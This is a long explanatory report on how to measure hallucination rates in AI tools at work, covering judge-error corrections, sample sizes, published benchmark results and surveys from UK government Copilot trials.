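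Errors in the answer key matter most when measuring the best tools. If 2% of the key is wrong, a tool that makes no mistakes will appear to have an error rate of about 2%. The best agent in *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of 50 answers right, so a single mistake in the key could account for its only error or hide a second one. An expert should recheck every output marked wrong and some that passed, since a wrong answer will pass if it matches an error in the key.

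### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the rate. She needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. The judge's flags include the hallucinated outputs it catches and the sound ones it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

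Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of outputs. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4%. At that rate, 40 of 1,000 outputs contain a hallucination, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 sound outputs, so 48 of its 80 flags are false alarms despite its specificity of 0.95.

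Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error balance at a true rate of 20% for the judge in the example, and at about 6% for one like HHEM-2.3 on summaries of short meetings.

When hallucinations are rare, a small error in the judge's specificity changes the corrected rate a lot, because the correction subtracts one small number from another. In the example, changing the specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 lowers the corrected rate to 1.4%, and changing it to 0.97 raises the rate to 6.5%. A small test cannot measure specificity that precisely. If the judge passes 190 of 200 sound outputs, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.97, which would put the corrected rate between zero and nearly 7%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since any value from 0.70 to 0.90 gives a rate between 3.5% and 4.6%. *Bias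 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable for any judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

The correction can even leave the rate less certain than ignoring the judge would. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 model labels, and experts have labelled another 208 outputs, of which 8 contain a hallucination. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a corrected rate of 4%, plus or minus about 4.7 percentage points, while the 208 expert labels alone give about 4%, plus or minus 2.7 points. More model labels would not solve this, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of output the experts should label more of. In this case, the experts should label mostly sound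 outputs.

The judge must also be as accurate on the outputs it judges later as on those used to test it. Tamber and colleagues' judge had a specificity of 87%, but they tested it on articles chosen because hallucination detectors had disagreed about them. If the judge did as badly on routine summaries, a tool that hallucinates in 4% of them would appear to hallucinate in 16%. The judge probably does better on routine summaries, so correcting with the 87% figure would probably make the estimated rate far too low.

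### How many outputs to test

Suppose an expert finds hallucinations in 10 of 200 outputs and makes no mistakes. The rate in the sample is 5%, but another 200 outputs would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval works well for low rates. With p for the rate in the sample, n for the number of outputs and z = 1.96, it is

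(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For 10 errors in 200 outputs, the interval is about 2.7% to 9.0%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), gives 2.0% to 8.0%. It fails when the expert finds no errors, because it then gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

Finding no hallucinations in a sample doesn't show that the tool never hallucinates. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 outputs would be 0.97 to the power 100, or just under 5%, so a clean sample of 100 is still compatible with a rate of about 3%. More generally, the upper limit on the rate after a clean sample is about 3 divided by the number of outputs. An employer that wants to rule out a rate above 1% therefore needs about 300 outputs with no hallucinations.

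Telling two tools apart takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs the following number of outputs from each tool:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

With 200 outputs from each tool, she would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the difference, even though one tool hallucinates twice as often as the other. She would need fewer outputs if both tools worked on the same tasks and tended to fail on the same ones.

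Errors cluster within documents, as they did in the answer that wrongly described an employee as a contractor, so claims from one document do not count as separate evidence in these formulas. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims per document and r measures how alike claims from the same document are. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 claims from 50 reports, with 20 claims in each and r = 0.1. The sample is equivalent to about 345 independent claims. If 5% of the claims are wrong, the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.4.

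Evaluators can also use a method that doesn't require knowing r. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers, drew 82 whole papers at random from its sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result. It did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each draw takes all the items from a paper together, so the interval reflects how similar they are. The study also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each round, so the interval covers the judge's errors too.

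A large sample does not remove the judge's errors. Vectara scores summaries of about 7,700 articles, enough to measure a 5% rate to within about half a percentage point. That margin covers only sampling error, and the true rate could still differ by several points if HHEM, the model that judges the summaries, misses many hallucinations.

### Model judges alone, or with expert labels

The main reason to rely on model judges alone is that they save work. Comparing two tools with rates of 2% and 4% takes about 2,280 outputs. Physicians would need 380 hours to grade them at ten minutes each, while a model that takes 22 seconds per summary would need 14. A model can also search the web for every claim and recheck a tool after each update. Some decisions don't require an exact rate. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two tools, it will usually rank them correctly in a large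 enough sample, even if its estimates of both rates are wrong.

An evaluator cannot assume that a judge treats two tools alike, because it may favour one developer's model or penalise a tool that adds correct details. In Valjakka and colleagues' test, one judge wrongly flagged 53% of the sound answers, but only 23% after the extra details were removed. Vectara, which sells an alternative to language-model judges, warns of an "echo chamber" when one model judges another. The concern is reasonable because similar models may share a mistaken belief, and adding more of them to a panel would not reveal it. The evidence is strong enough that an employer should not publish a rate from a model judge that nobody has tested on the employer's own outputs.

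A good compromise is to use a few expert labels to correct many model labels. In prediction-powered inference, experts label a random sample of the outputs and the model labels all of them. The estimate starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it for how typical their sample was:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the experts' sample)

Suppose experts find hallucinations in 9 of 200 outputs, or 4.5%. The judge flags 8.5% of these outputs but 8% of the rest, so the experts' sample probably contained slightly more bad outputs than usual. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 4.5% + 0.4 × (8% − 8.5%) = 4.3%. The judge flags too many outputs, but this doesn't skew the estimate because it raises both of the judge's rates. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge.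 With a well-chosen λ, it is also at least as precise as the expert labels alone, which the sensitivity and specificity correction does not guarantee.

How much expert work this saves depends on the judge's accuracy, and a mediocre judge saves little when hallucinations are rare. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. If the true rate is 4% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the squared correlation is 0.29, so an employer that would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels would need about 710. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, it would need about 300.

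Lee and colleagues object that this method becomes biased if the experts' sample differs from the outputs under test, whereas the older correction still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An employer can avoid this bias by drawing the experts' sample at random from the outputs it wants to measure, and drawing a new one when the tool or the mix of tasks changes. The experts should label their sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, because copying the judge's mistakes would make it look more accurate than it is.

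## Measured rates in different kinds of work

Published hallucination rates for work-related tasks range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what evaluators count and the total they divide it by, so the figures do not show that a model is safer for an analyst than for a lawyer. Developers have also released newer versions of most of the models below since these evaluations, so the rates are more informative about kinds of task than about current products.

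### Summarising documents

Vectara's leaderboard measures how often models hallucinate when summarising a user-supplied document, a common office task. Each model gets an article and an instruction to use only what is in it. Vectara's classifier, HHEM, then checks each summary for hallucinations, and the rate is the share of summaries in which it finds any.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles it had used in its test for two years, because the best models' scores had become too close to help a buyer choose between them. The new set has more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Vectara classes about half of them as complex, such as a page from a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Its example of a simple text is a news article about panic attacks.

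Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, was at 13.6%.

Vectara retested many of the same models, so the rise does not mean that models got worse. Vectara also rewrote the prompt, which now forbids inference and limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length. Those rules ought to make hallucinations less likely, so the harder articles probably caused the rise, though nobody can tell from the two sets of scores how much of it they caused. A buyer who compares one model's old score with another's new one will be badly misled.

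Comparisons within the new set are cleaner because the model, prompt and judge stay the same. Every model Vectara charted had a higher rate on complex articles than on simple ones, and rates generally rose with article length. The rise with length may be partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. The judge may also account for some of the trend, since HHEM caught a larger share of the hallucinated meeting summaries when the source was long.

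The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates from the judge that Tamber and colleagues built, which is given human-labelled examples before it decides. The rates were 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. These rates can be compared with each other but not with HHEM's, because the two judges give different figures.

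### Answering a reporter's questions from documents

Hagar and colleagues tested a newsroom task in July and August 2025. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked three tools five questions each, which ranged from a broad request for the main arguments to a precise one about testimony in particular court cases. They asked every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence.

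ChatGPT (running GPT-5) hallucinated in 4 of 10 responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 6 of 15, a rate of 40% for each. NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them, hallucinated in 2 of 15, or 13%. (The paper's results section swaps the ChatGPT and Gemini counts, but its methods section and totals fit the order given here.) The 95% confidence intervals are about 17% to 69% for ChatGPT, 20% to 64% for Gemini and 4% to 38% for NotebookLM. Hagar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can't establish precise rates. NotebookLM may well be better at this task, but the sample is too small for a newsroom to rely on the threefold difference.

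ChatGPT and Gemini produced faulty responses at the same rate, but a faulty Gemini response contained four hallucinations on average, compared with 1.5 for ChatGPT. Across all responses, Gemini averaged 1.6 hallucinations per response and ChatGPT 0.6, although Gemini was also tested in the 300-document condition.

Most of the errors were reasonable-sounding commentary, such as a remark that an article was written for a general audience, and few were invented names or numbers. The researcher graded about a third of the hallucinations as mild, half as moderate and 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described the proposed ban as a response in kind to Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned. An editor would correct that but might leave in the remark about a general audience.

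The public broadcasters' study of AI answers is far larger, but it covered questions about the news, so the small study is more useful to a reporter who wants to know how well a tool reads a folder of court papers.

### Law, academic research and medicine

Most tests mark a model on one answer to one question, but people at work tend to ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations instead. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness will testify that the mechanic had talked the night before about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. The model is asked whether the testimony is admissible.

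A conversation goes like this:

1. The model under test answers the opening question.
2. A second model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up.
3. The model under test answers with the whole conversation in its context.
4. The second model asks one more follow-up, which gives three answers in all.

Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For law, research and medicine, the judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support what the model wrote. In one case a model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and wrote that the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

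To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of these three fields, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. For programming, the judge instead reads the whole response and flags it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The table shows results for some of the strongest models at their default reasoning effort.

| Model | Legal cases (per claim) | Research (per claim) | Medical guidelines (per claim) | Programming (per response) |
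|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |

Fan and colleagues also publish an average for each model, such as 30.2% for Opus 4.5 with search. This average combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per response, so readers can use it to rank models on this test, but it is not the rate of any particular kind of error.

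The hallucination rates per claim are high, but they include true statements whose citations don't support them. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from answers about research. The judge agreed with them on 97% of the references, but on only 88% of the decisions about whether the source supported the claim.

**Law.** At default effort, about a third of the best models' legal claims failed, with or without search. Most of the questions come from the set that *Hallucination-Free?* used to test legal research products in 2024, and some are new ones modelled on California bar examinations. They are closer to a law student's work than to a practising lawyer's, which usually starts from a client's documents. They also provide little evidence about how models handle questions with false legal premises. A model that accepts such a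 premise will give a confident answer about a rule that doesn't exist. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study of general-purpose models, asked such questions because someone who half remembers the law may ask them.

**Medicine.** The medical questions resemble written exam questions. One asks the model to discuss how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, according to authoritative guidelines. Search cut the hallucination rate from 85.6% to 29.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2, so a doctor who uses a model to look up guidelines should at least leave search on. These rates don't apply to software that writes up consultations, because that is a grounded task. A clinic would have to check the software's notes against recordings of what the doctor and patient said.

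Two of the rates in the table are higher with web search. GPT-5.2's rate in law rises from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate in programming rises from 25.7% to 29.0%. Both rises are small enough to be chance. With about 1,500 claims in each condition, a gap of around 3.4 percentage points would be unremarkable even if every claim were independent. With 600 responses, a gap of 5 points would also be unremarkable. Search clearly did not help in these two cases, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

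Search reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Only 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims were unsupported, perhaps because Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT more research papers. If so, some of Opus 4.5's advantage came from citing sources that are easier to read, and a researcher might still prefer the papers.

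### Data analysis

In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a database without a question to answer. In their benchmark, DDR-Bench, the agent is given only the patient, person or company to examine. It writes its own queries, decides when it has enough information and reports what it found. The three databases hold hospital records, readings from wearable devices and the financial statements of US companies.

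The researchers measured hallucination by sampling 1,850 findings from ten models and comparing each finding with everything the model had seen. Average rates ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next, with GPT-5.2 at 1.0% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 4.1%. Two of the ten averages are above 5%, although every model is described as below 5% in the paper's text. Eight of the 30 rates for one model on one database are also above 5%, and the highest is 9.1% for MiniMax-M2 on hospital records. These 30 rates are imprecise because each is based on about 62 findings on average, so one more hallucination would typically add 1.6 percentage points.

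The rates of 0.6 to 5.7% are low partly because Liu, Yu and colleagues counted only correct facts that the data could not have shown. They wanted to know whether models were reporting things they remembered from training. The rates therefore leave out false claims, such as an agent describing a falling trend as a rising one. The researchers found mistakes of this kind when they examined 206 failures by hand, along with claims about causes that went beyond the data. An analyst's exposure to false statements is therefore higher than these rates, but the study does not measure by how much.

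The hallucinations that were counted can still matter. With company accounts, agents sometimes attributed a change in the figures to a real acquisition that was not in the data. With hospital records, some queries returned only part of a patient's medication list, and the model added drugs that people with the same condition usually take. The guess may be right, but a doctor who reads the report needs to know what this patient was given.

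A low hallucination rate also didn't mean the agents did the job well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest on the benchmark, but its reports supported only 48% of the facts that experts had confirmed an agent could find. The most common failure was not searching far enough.

### Software

Programmers can extend an AI agent with a "skill", a small bundle of written instructions for doing one task. One public registry lists more than 1.7 million skills, so many programmers ask the agent which one to install. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often the recommended skill does not exist. The researchers sent 15,000 requests to 12 set-ups, four of which were models on their own and eight of which were agents. Two-thirds of the requests described a real skill and asked for its name, and the rest came from developer forums.

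The grading in this study is unusually reliable because a name either exists or it doesn't. Yuan and colleagues searched for each name in the registries and then on GitHub, and counted it as invented only if they found it in neither. The rates ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for the OpenCode agent running the small model Ministral-3 8B. Many of the invented names described an ability, such as "file-system-operations", and others borrowed the name of a well-known product. These errors are also a security risk, because an attacker could publish a harmful skill under a name that agents keep inventing.

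The denominator is the number of different names a set-up recommended, so a name recommended a hundred times counts once and a request that produced no name doesn't count. This makes some comparisons misleading. Claude Code recommended nothing for 91% of requests, and it invented 81 of the 234 different names it did recommend, a rate of 34.6%. GPT-5.4-mini invented 363 of 5,602, a rate of only 6.5%. A programmer has more reason to doubt a name from Claude Code, even though Claude Code invented fewer names in total.

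Invented names were more common in answers to forum questions (43.1% on average) than in answers to requests based on a real skill (29.4%). For many forum questions, no suitable skill exists, and the correct answer is that there is none. The forum rate is closer to what a programmer would see in practice.

HalluHard's programming questions test how often models write code that uses functions or packages that do not exist. Models invented functions more often than packages. GPT-5.2-thinking with web search had the lowest rate, making at least one such error in 15.8% of responses.

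### Why the rates differ

The six sets of rates below come from tests that each count something different, so the rates in the last column cannot be used to rank the kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Test | What counts | Divided by | Judge | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Vectara | A summary that HHEM scores below 0.5 | Summaries | Classifier | 3.3% to at least 13.6% |
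| Newsroom questions | Hagar and colleagues | A response with any unsupported statement | Responses | One researcher | 13% to 40% |
| Law, research and medicine | Fan and colleagues | A claim with a wrong or unsupportive source | Sampled claims | Model with web search | 29.2% to 96.9% |
| Programming | Fan and colleagues | A response with an invented package or function | Responses | Model with web search | 15.8% to 74.6% |
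| Data analysis | Liu, Yu and colleagues | A finding with a true fact that the data does not show | Sampled findings | Researchers' annotation | 0.6% to 5.7% |
| Agent skills | Yuan and colleagues | A name that does not exist | Different names recommended | Registry and GitHub search | 6.5% to 62.0% |

The definition of hallucination alone can produce a large gap between measured rates. HalluHard judged the same research claims from GPT-5.2 with search in two ways, and found a faulty reference in 6.4% of them and a source that did not support the claim in 51.6%. The first figure is close to the 6.57% rate of invented citations that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found in GPT-5.1's legal drafts. Because the two studies looked for different faults, comparing that 6.57% with HalluHard's 35.6% for law does not show that GPT-5.2 was far worse than GPT-5.1.

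**Supplying sources** is the best-supported way to reduce hallucination. Yuan and colleagues gave four small open models the same 2,000 requests twice. The second time, a program added the ten closest real skills to each request and told the model to choose only from those. The average rate of invented skill names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. The share of requests with no recommendation also fell, from 74% to 68%, so the improvement didn't come from declining more often. The program added the list and the instruction together, so the test can't separate their effects. A real skill can still be the wrong one for the request, and even the best-protected set-up named the right skill only about one time in six.

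Web search helped much less on the same task. A model that searches for "file-system-operations" finds plenty of pages about operating on files, but none that show whether a skill of that name exists. The model needs a source that can settle the question rather than just more text. For an office, that source is usually its own price list or policy manual.

Models don't always score higher when they are given source material. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores from Google DeepMind's FACTS tests. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of questions accurately from memory and 73.2% with search. Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored 76.4% from memory and 69.0% on tasks with a supplied document. The tests use different questions and marking rules, so neither gap measures the effect of sources alone.

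**The demand for citations** probably raises HalluHard's rates, because each claim can then fail in two ways. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family can get down to about 1% on LongFact, an older test of long factual answers, even without browsing. On HalluHard's three claim-based fields, GPT-5-thinking's rates were 47% to 87%, also without search. But the two tests also differ in topics, conversation format and judge, and every HalluHard question asked for citations, so there is no comparison group without them. NotebookLM's low rate hints that citations don't always raise the rate. A tool that cites passages it has just retrieved may hallucinate less than a model that has to recall its sources, though NotebookLM also differed from its rivals in other ways.

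HalluHard tested **obscure facts** in a separate experiment, which asked short questions about little-known artworks and papers and used the same wording to ask about made-up ones. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and to give wrong answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training text just enough to prompt a guess, which fits the argument about rare birthdays from Kalai and colleagues. Models may make the same mistake when asked about a small supplier or a minor local regulation. Because the experiment compares obscure items with made-up ones, it does not measure how much worse models do on obscure facts than on famous ones.

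The effect of **long conversations** is harder to measure because the question changes at each turn, so a change in the hallucination rate can't be attributed to length alone. In the fields that required citations, the rates in HalluHard rose from the first answer to the third. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes, although a model might also produce the same wrong reference twice from training. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function. A fair test would put the same last question to the model in a new conversation. Employees can easily do this too whenever an answer looks doubtful.

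Test difficulty affects measured hallucination rates. The clearest evidence is Vectara's comparison of simple and complex articles, where only the text changed. This is a reason to check what material was used in tests with very low or very high rates.

Newer and larger models usually did better on HalluHard when given the same opening questions and scored by the same judge. Without thinking, GPT-5.2 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 in all four fields, for example 72.7% compared with 92.8% in medicine. Size helped in law, where the rate was 77.3% for GPT-5-nano, 63.5% for GPT-5-mini and 52.8% for GPT-5, but hardly at all in medicine. Turning thinking on at low effort cut GPT-5.2's legal rate from 46.4% to 28.8%. More effort had no steady effect (33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high), and Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout. At higher effort, models also write longer answers with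 more claims and references. On Vectara's summaries, the new Gemini 3 Pro had four times the rate of the older and lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so an upgrade that gives an employer better answers from memory may not improve its summaries.

The software around a model can affect its hallucination rate as much as the choice of model does. In the skills study, GPT-5.4-mini invented 6.5% of names when it ran alone, 23.3% inside the agent OpenCode and 25.5% inside another agent, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate instead fell from 49.4% alone to 34.6% inside Claude Code. All runs used the same requests and registry check, although GPT-5.4-mini's search tool changed along with the agent. A rate measured on a model alone is therefore a poor guide to a product built on it, and employers should test the product their staff will use.

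## What employees notice, check and report

An employer without the budget to check hundreds of outputs can ask staff whether they have noticed the tool hallucinate. This measures the share of employees who have noticed a hallucination, whereas a hallucination rate is the share of outputs or claims that contain one. The share of employees also rises with how heavily they use the tool and how easily they can spot its errors, so it may be higher for a tool that rarely hallucinates than for a much worse one.

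### The Department for Business and Trade's Copilot trial

From October to December 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The diary in which they recorded a week's uses that November also had a sheet of questions about the trial so far. One asked whether they had "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact". The response rate was 32%, and the department published the answers of 300 people in August 2025:

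| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes | 22% |
| No | 43% |
| Don't know | 11% |
| Did not answer | 22% |
| Had not used Copilot | 3% |

The 22% is a share of everyone who returned a diary. Among those who answered yes or no, 34% had come across false or misleading information. If everyone who didn't know or didn't answer had also come across some, the share would be 54%. The department says it is unclear whether people skipped the question because they couldn't identify hallucinations, couldn't remember any or didn't want to say.

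The wording is broader than most definitions of hallucination, because a summary can mislead by leaving something out. The department describes the 43% as people who found no hallucination at any point in the pilot, but most of them filled in the diary between 17 and 23 November, more than five weeks before the pilot ended.

In addition to using the diary, the department's researchers watched 11 people do invented work tasks in February and March 2025, some with Copilot and some without. Six people analysed a dataset in Excel and put the results on a slide. The other five compared two reports and wrote a short email about them. A researcher who didn't know who had used Copilot then scored each piece of work from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

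| Task | People with and without Copilot | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slide | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summary of two reports | 3 and 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Email | 3 and 2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

These samples are so small that one person's score can move the average of a two-person group by two points. Three whole-number scores cannot average 1.5, so the researcher either gave half marks or scored only two of the three outputs. The department treats the results as supplementary and says that differences in skill may explain them.

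The scores also apply to finished work, after participants had corrected the errors they noticed and added mistakes of their own, so they aren't hallucination rates. They are still useful to an employer, and they give some reason to doubt what people say about their own work. In the diary, respondents were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74% of their data analyses and estimated that it saved them time. In the observed sessions, the people who used it for data analysis were slower and less accurate than those who didn't. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but satisfied users may not have noticed the errors.

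Users differed in how much they checked Copilot's output. In 13 interviews with licence holders, the department found that people generally trusted Copilot with basic tasks and regularly checked its output before using it. One advised colleagues "always to double check the outcome from Copilot". But some did not check every output, and some said they might not review one thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. A lighter review is reasonable for a private note, as long as the note isn't later used to write a briefing.

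For 51% of emails and 48% of meeting summaries, diary respondents said they spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot. They may have had less to correct, or taken less care. The department asked whether people had checked each output, but its chart combines those who hadn't with those who found the comparison meaningless. Together they account for 7 of 48 data analyses (15%).

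### Why the share who notice does not reveal the rate

Suppose each output contains a hallucination with probability p, and the employee who receives it notices with probability d. The chance that an output contains a hallucination and she notices it is p × d, so the chance of getting through one output without noticing anything is 1 − pd. If the outputs are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − pd)ⁿ. The share of employees who notice at least one hallucination is therefore

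share who notice = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

The table applies the formula to an invented organisation with 1,000 users. The last column counts the outputs with a hallucination that nobody notices.

| Outputs that are wrong (p) | Errors noticed (d) | Outputs per person (n) | Share who notice at least one | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50 | 22% | 2,250 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 22% | 250 |
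| 5% | 20% | 50 | 39% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 100 | 39% | 4,500 |
| 2.5% | 10% | 100 | 22% | 2,250 |

A survey can give the same result, 22%, for a tool that is wrong 5% of the time and one that is wrong 1% of the time. In that case, the less accurate tool leaves nine times as many unnoticed errors, which are the ones most likely to end up in finished work.

The survey result can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. If training doubles the share of errors that staff notice from 10% to 20%, the share of people reporting a hallucination rises from 22% to 39%. A manager might conclude that the tool had got worse, even though fewer errors were going unnoticed. Doubling use has the same effect on the survey result, but it also doubles the number of unnoticed errors. If the tool's error rate halves while use doubles, the survey result stays the same despite the improvement.

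For the Business and Trade trial, the formula gives a rough lower limit on the hallucination rate but no upper limit. Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over the three months. The main diary week came a little over halfway through, so a typical respondent had probably taken about 45 actions by then. If each action produced one output, a share of 22% gives a pd of 1 − 0.78^(1/45), or about 0.55%. The hallucination rate could then be 0.55% if staff noticed every error, 5.5% if they noticed one in ten, or 11% if they noticed one in twenty.

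Even the lower limit is valid only if the outputs people noticed as false were false. If employees also reject a correct output as false with probability f, then pd in the formula becomes pd + (1 − p)f. For the tool that is wrong 1% of the time, with users who notice half of its errors, wrongly rejecting one correct output in 200 raises the share of users reporting a hallucination from 22% to 39%, and about half of the outputs they judged false were correct.

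People also differ in how much they use a model. When pd is 0.5%, someone with 10 outputs has a 5% chance of noticing at least one hallucination, and someone with 90 has a 36% chance. This fits the department's interviews, in which people who used Copilot less tended to report fewer inaccuracies. Those who used it only to improve the tone and grammar of their own emails reported no hallucinations, though that task also gives a model less opportunity to invent facts.

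Errors in AI output are hard to notice partly because a checker has no clear target. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, points out that a worker checking the output doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her as saying that it is also less obvious when to stop checking than when to stop writing. By contrast, the Australian officials who went through Deloitte's footnotes were looking for formatting errors, and they found some.

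### The Department for Work and Pensions' evaluation

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a larger UK trial of the same assistant, which the Department for Work and Pensions ran with 3,549 licence holders between October 2024 and March 2025. The department surveyed all of them in February 2025, and 48% replied. When asked to rate how accurately Copilot summarised Teams meetings, 85% chose "good" or "very good". The department did not report how many had encountered a hallucination.

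The two departments' results are compatible, because an employee who finds one invented decision in 50 meeting summaries could truthfully say both that she has seen false information and that the summaries are good. The Department for Business and Trade also warns against comparing its results with other departments', because each department designed its evaluation for its own purposes.

Errors in meeting summaries are relatively easy to notice for employees who were at the meeting, because they remember what people said. Users told the Department for Work and Pensions that their confidence in Copilot often came from knowing the material themselves, and they were warier when it drew on the web or dealt with unfamiliar content. But many also valued summaries as a way to catch up after an absence. Employees who missed the meeting gain the most from a summary and are the least able to tell when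 it is wrong. The 85% figure combines ratings from employees who attended the meetings and employees who missed them.

The department's 19 interviews suggest that users consistently reviewed and edited outputs before using them. Most saw this as part of their responsibility for the final product. They described the errors they found, such as irrelevant content or the wrong emphasis, as minor and manageable. One user said of meeting notes, "I barely have to update the notes", but another found that verifying results took so long that it would have been better to do the task by hand.

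These accounts may be too favourable. The interviewees were describing their diligence to their own employer. Licence holders had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and they were much keener on AI than the comparison group of staff without Copilot. By the time of the survey, 77% were extremely interested in keeping their licences. The department acknowledges that wanting to keep access may have affected answers about time savings, and it could also have affected the accuracy ratings.

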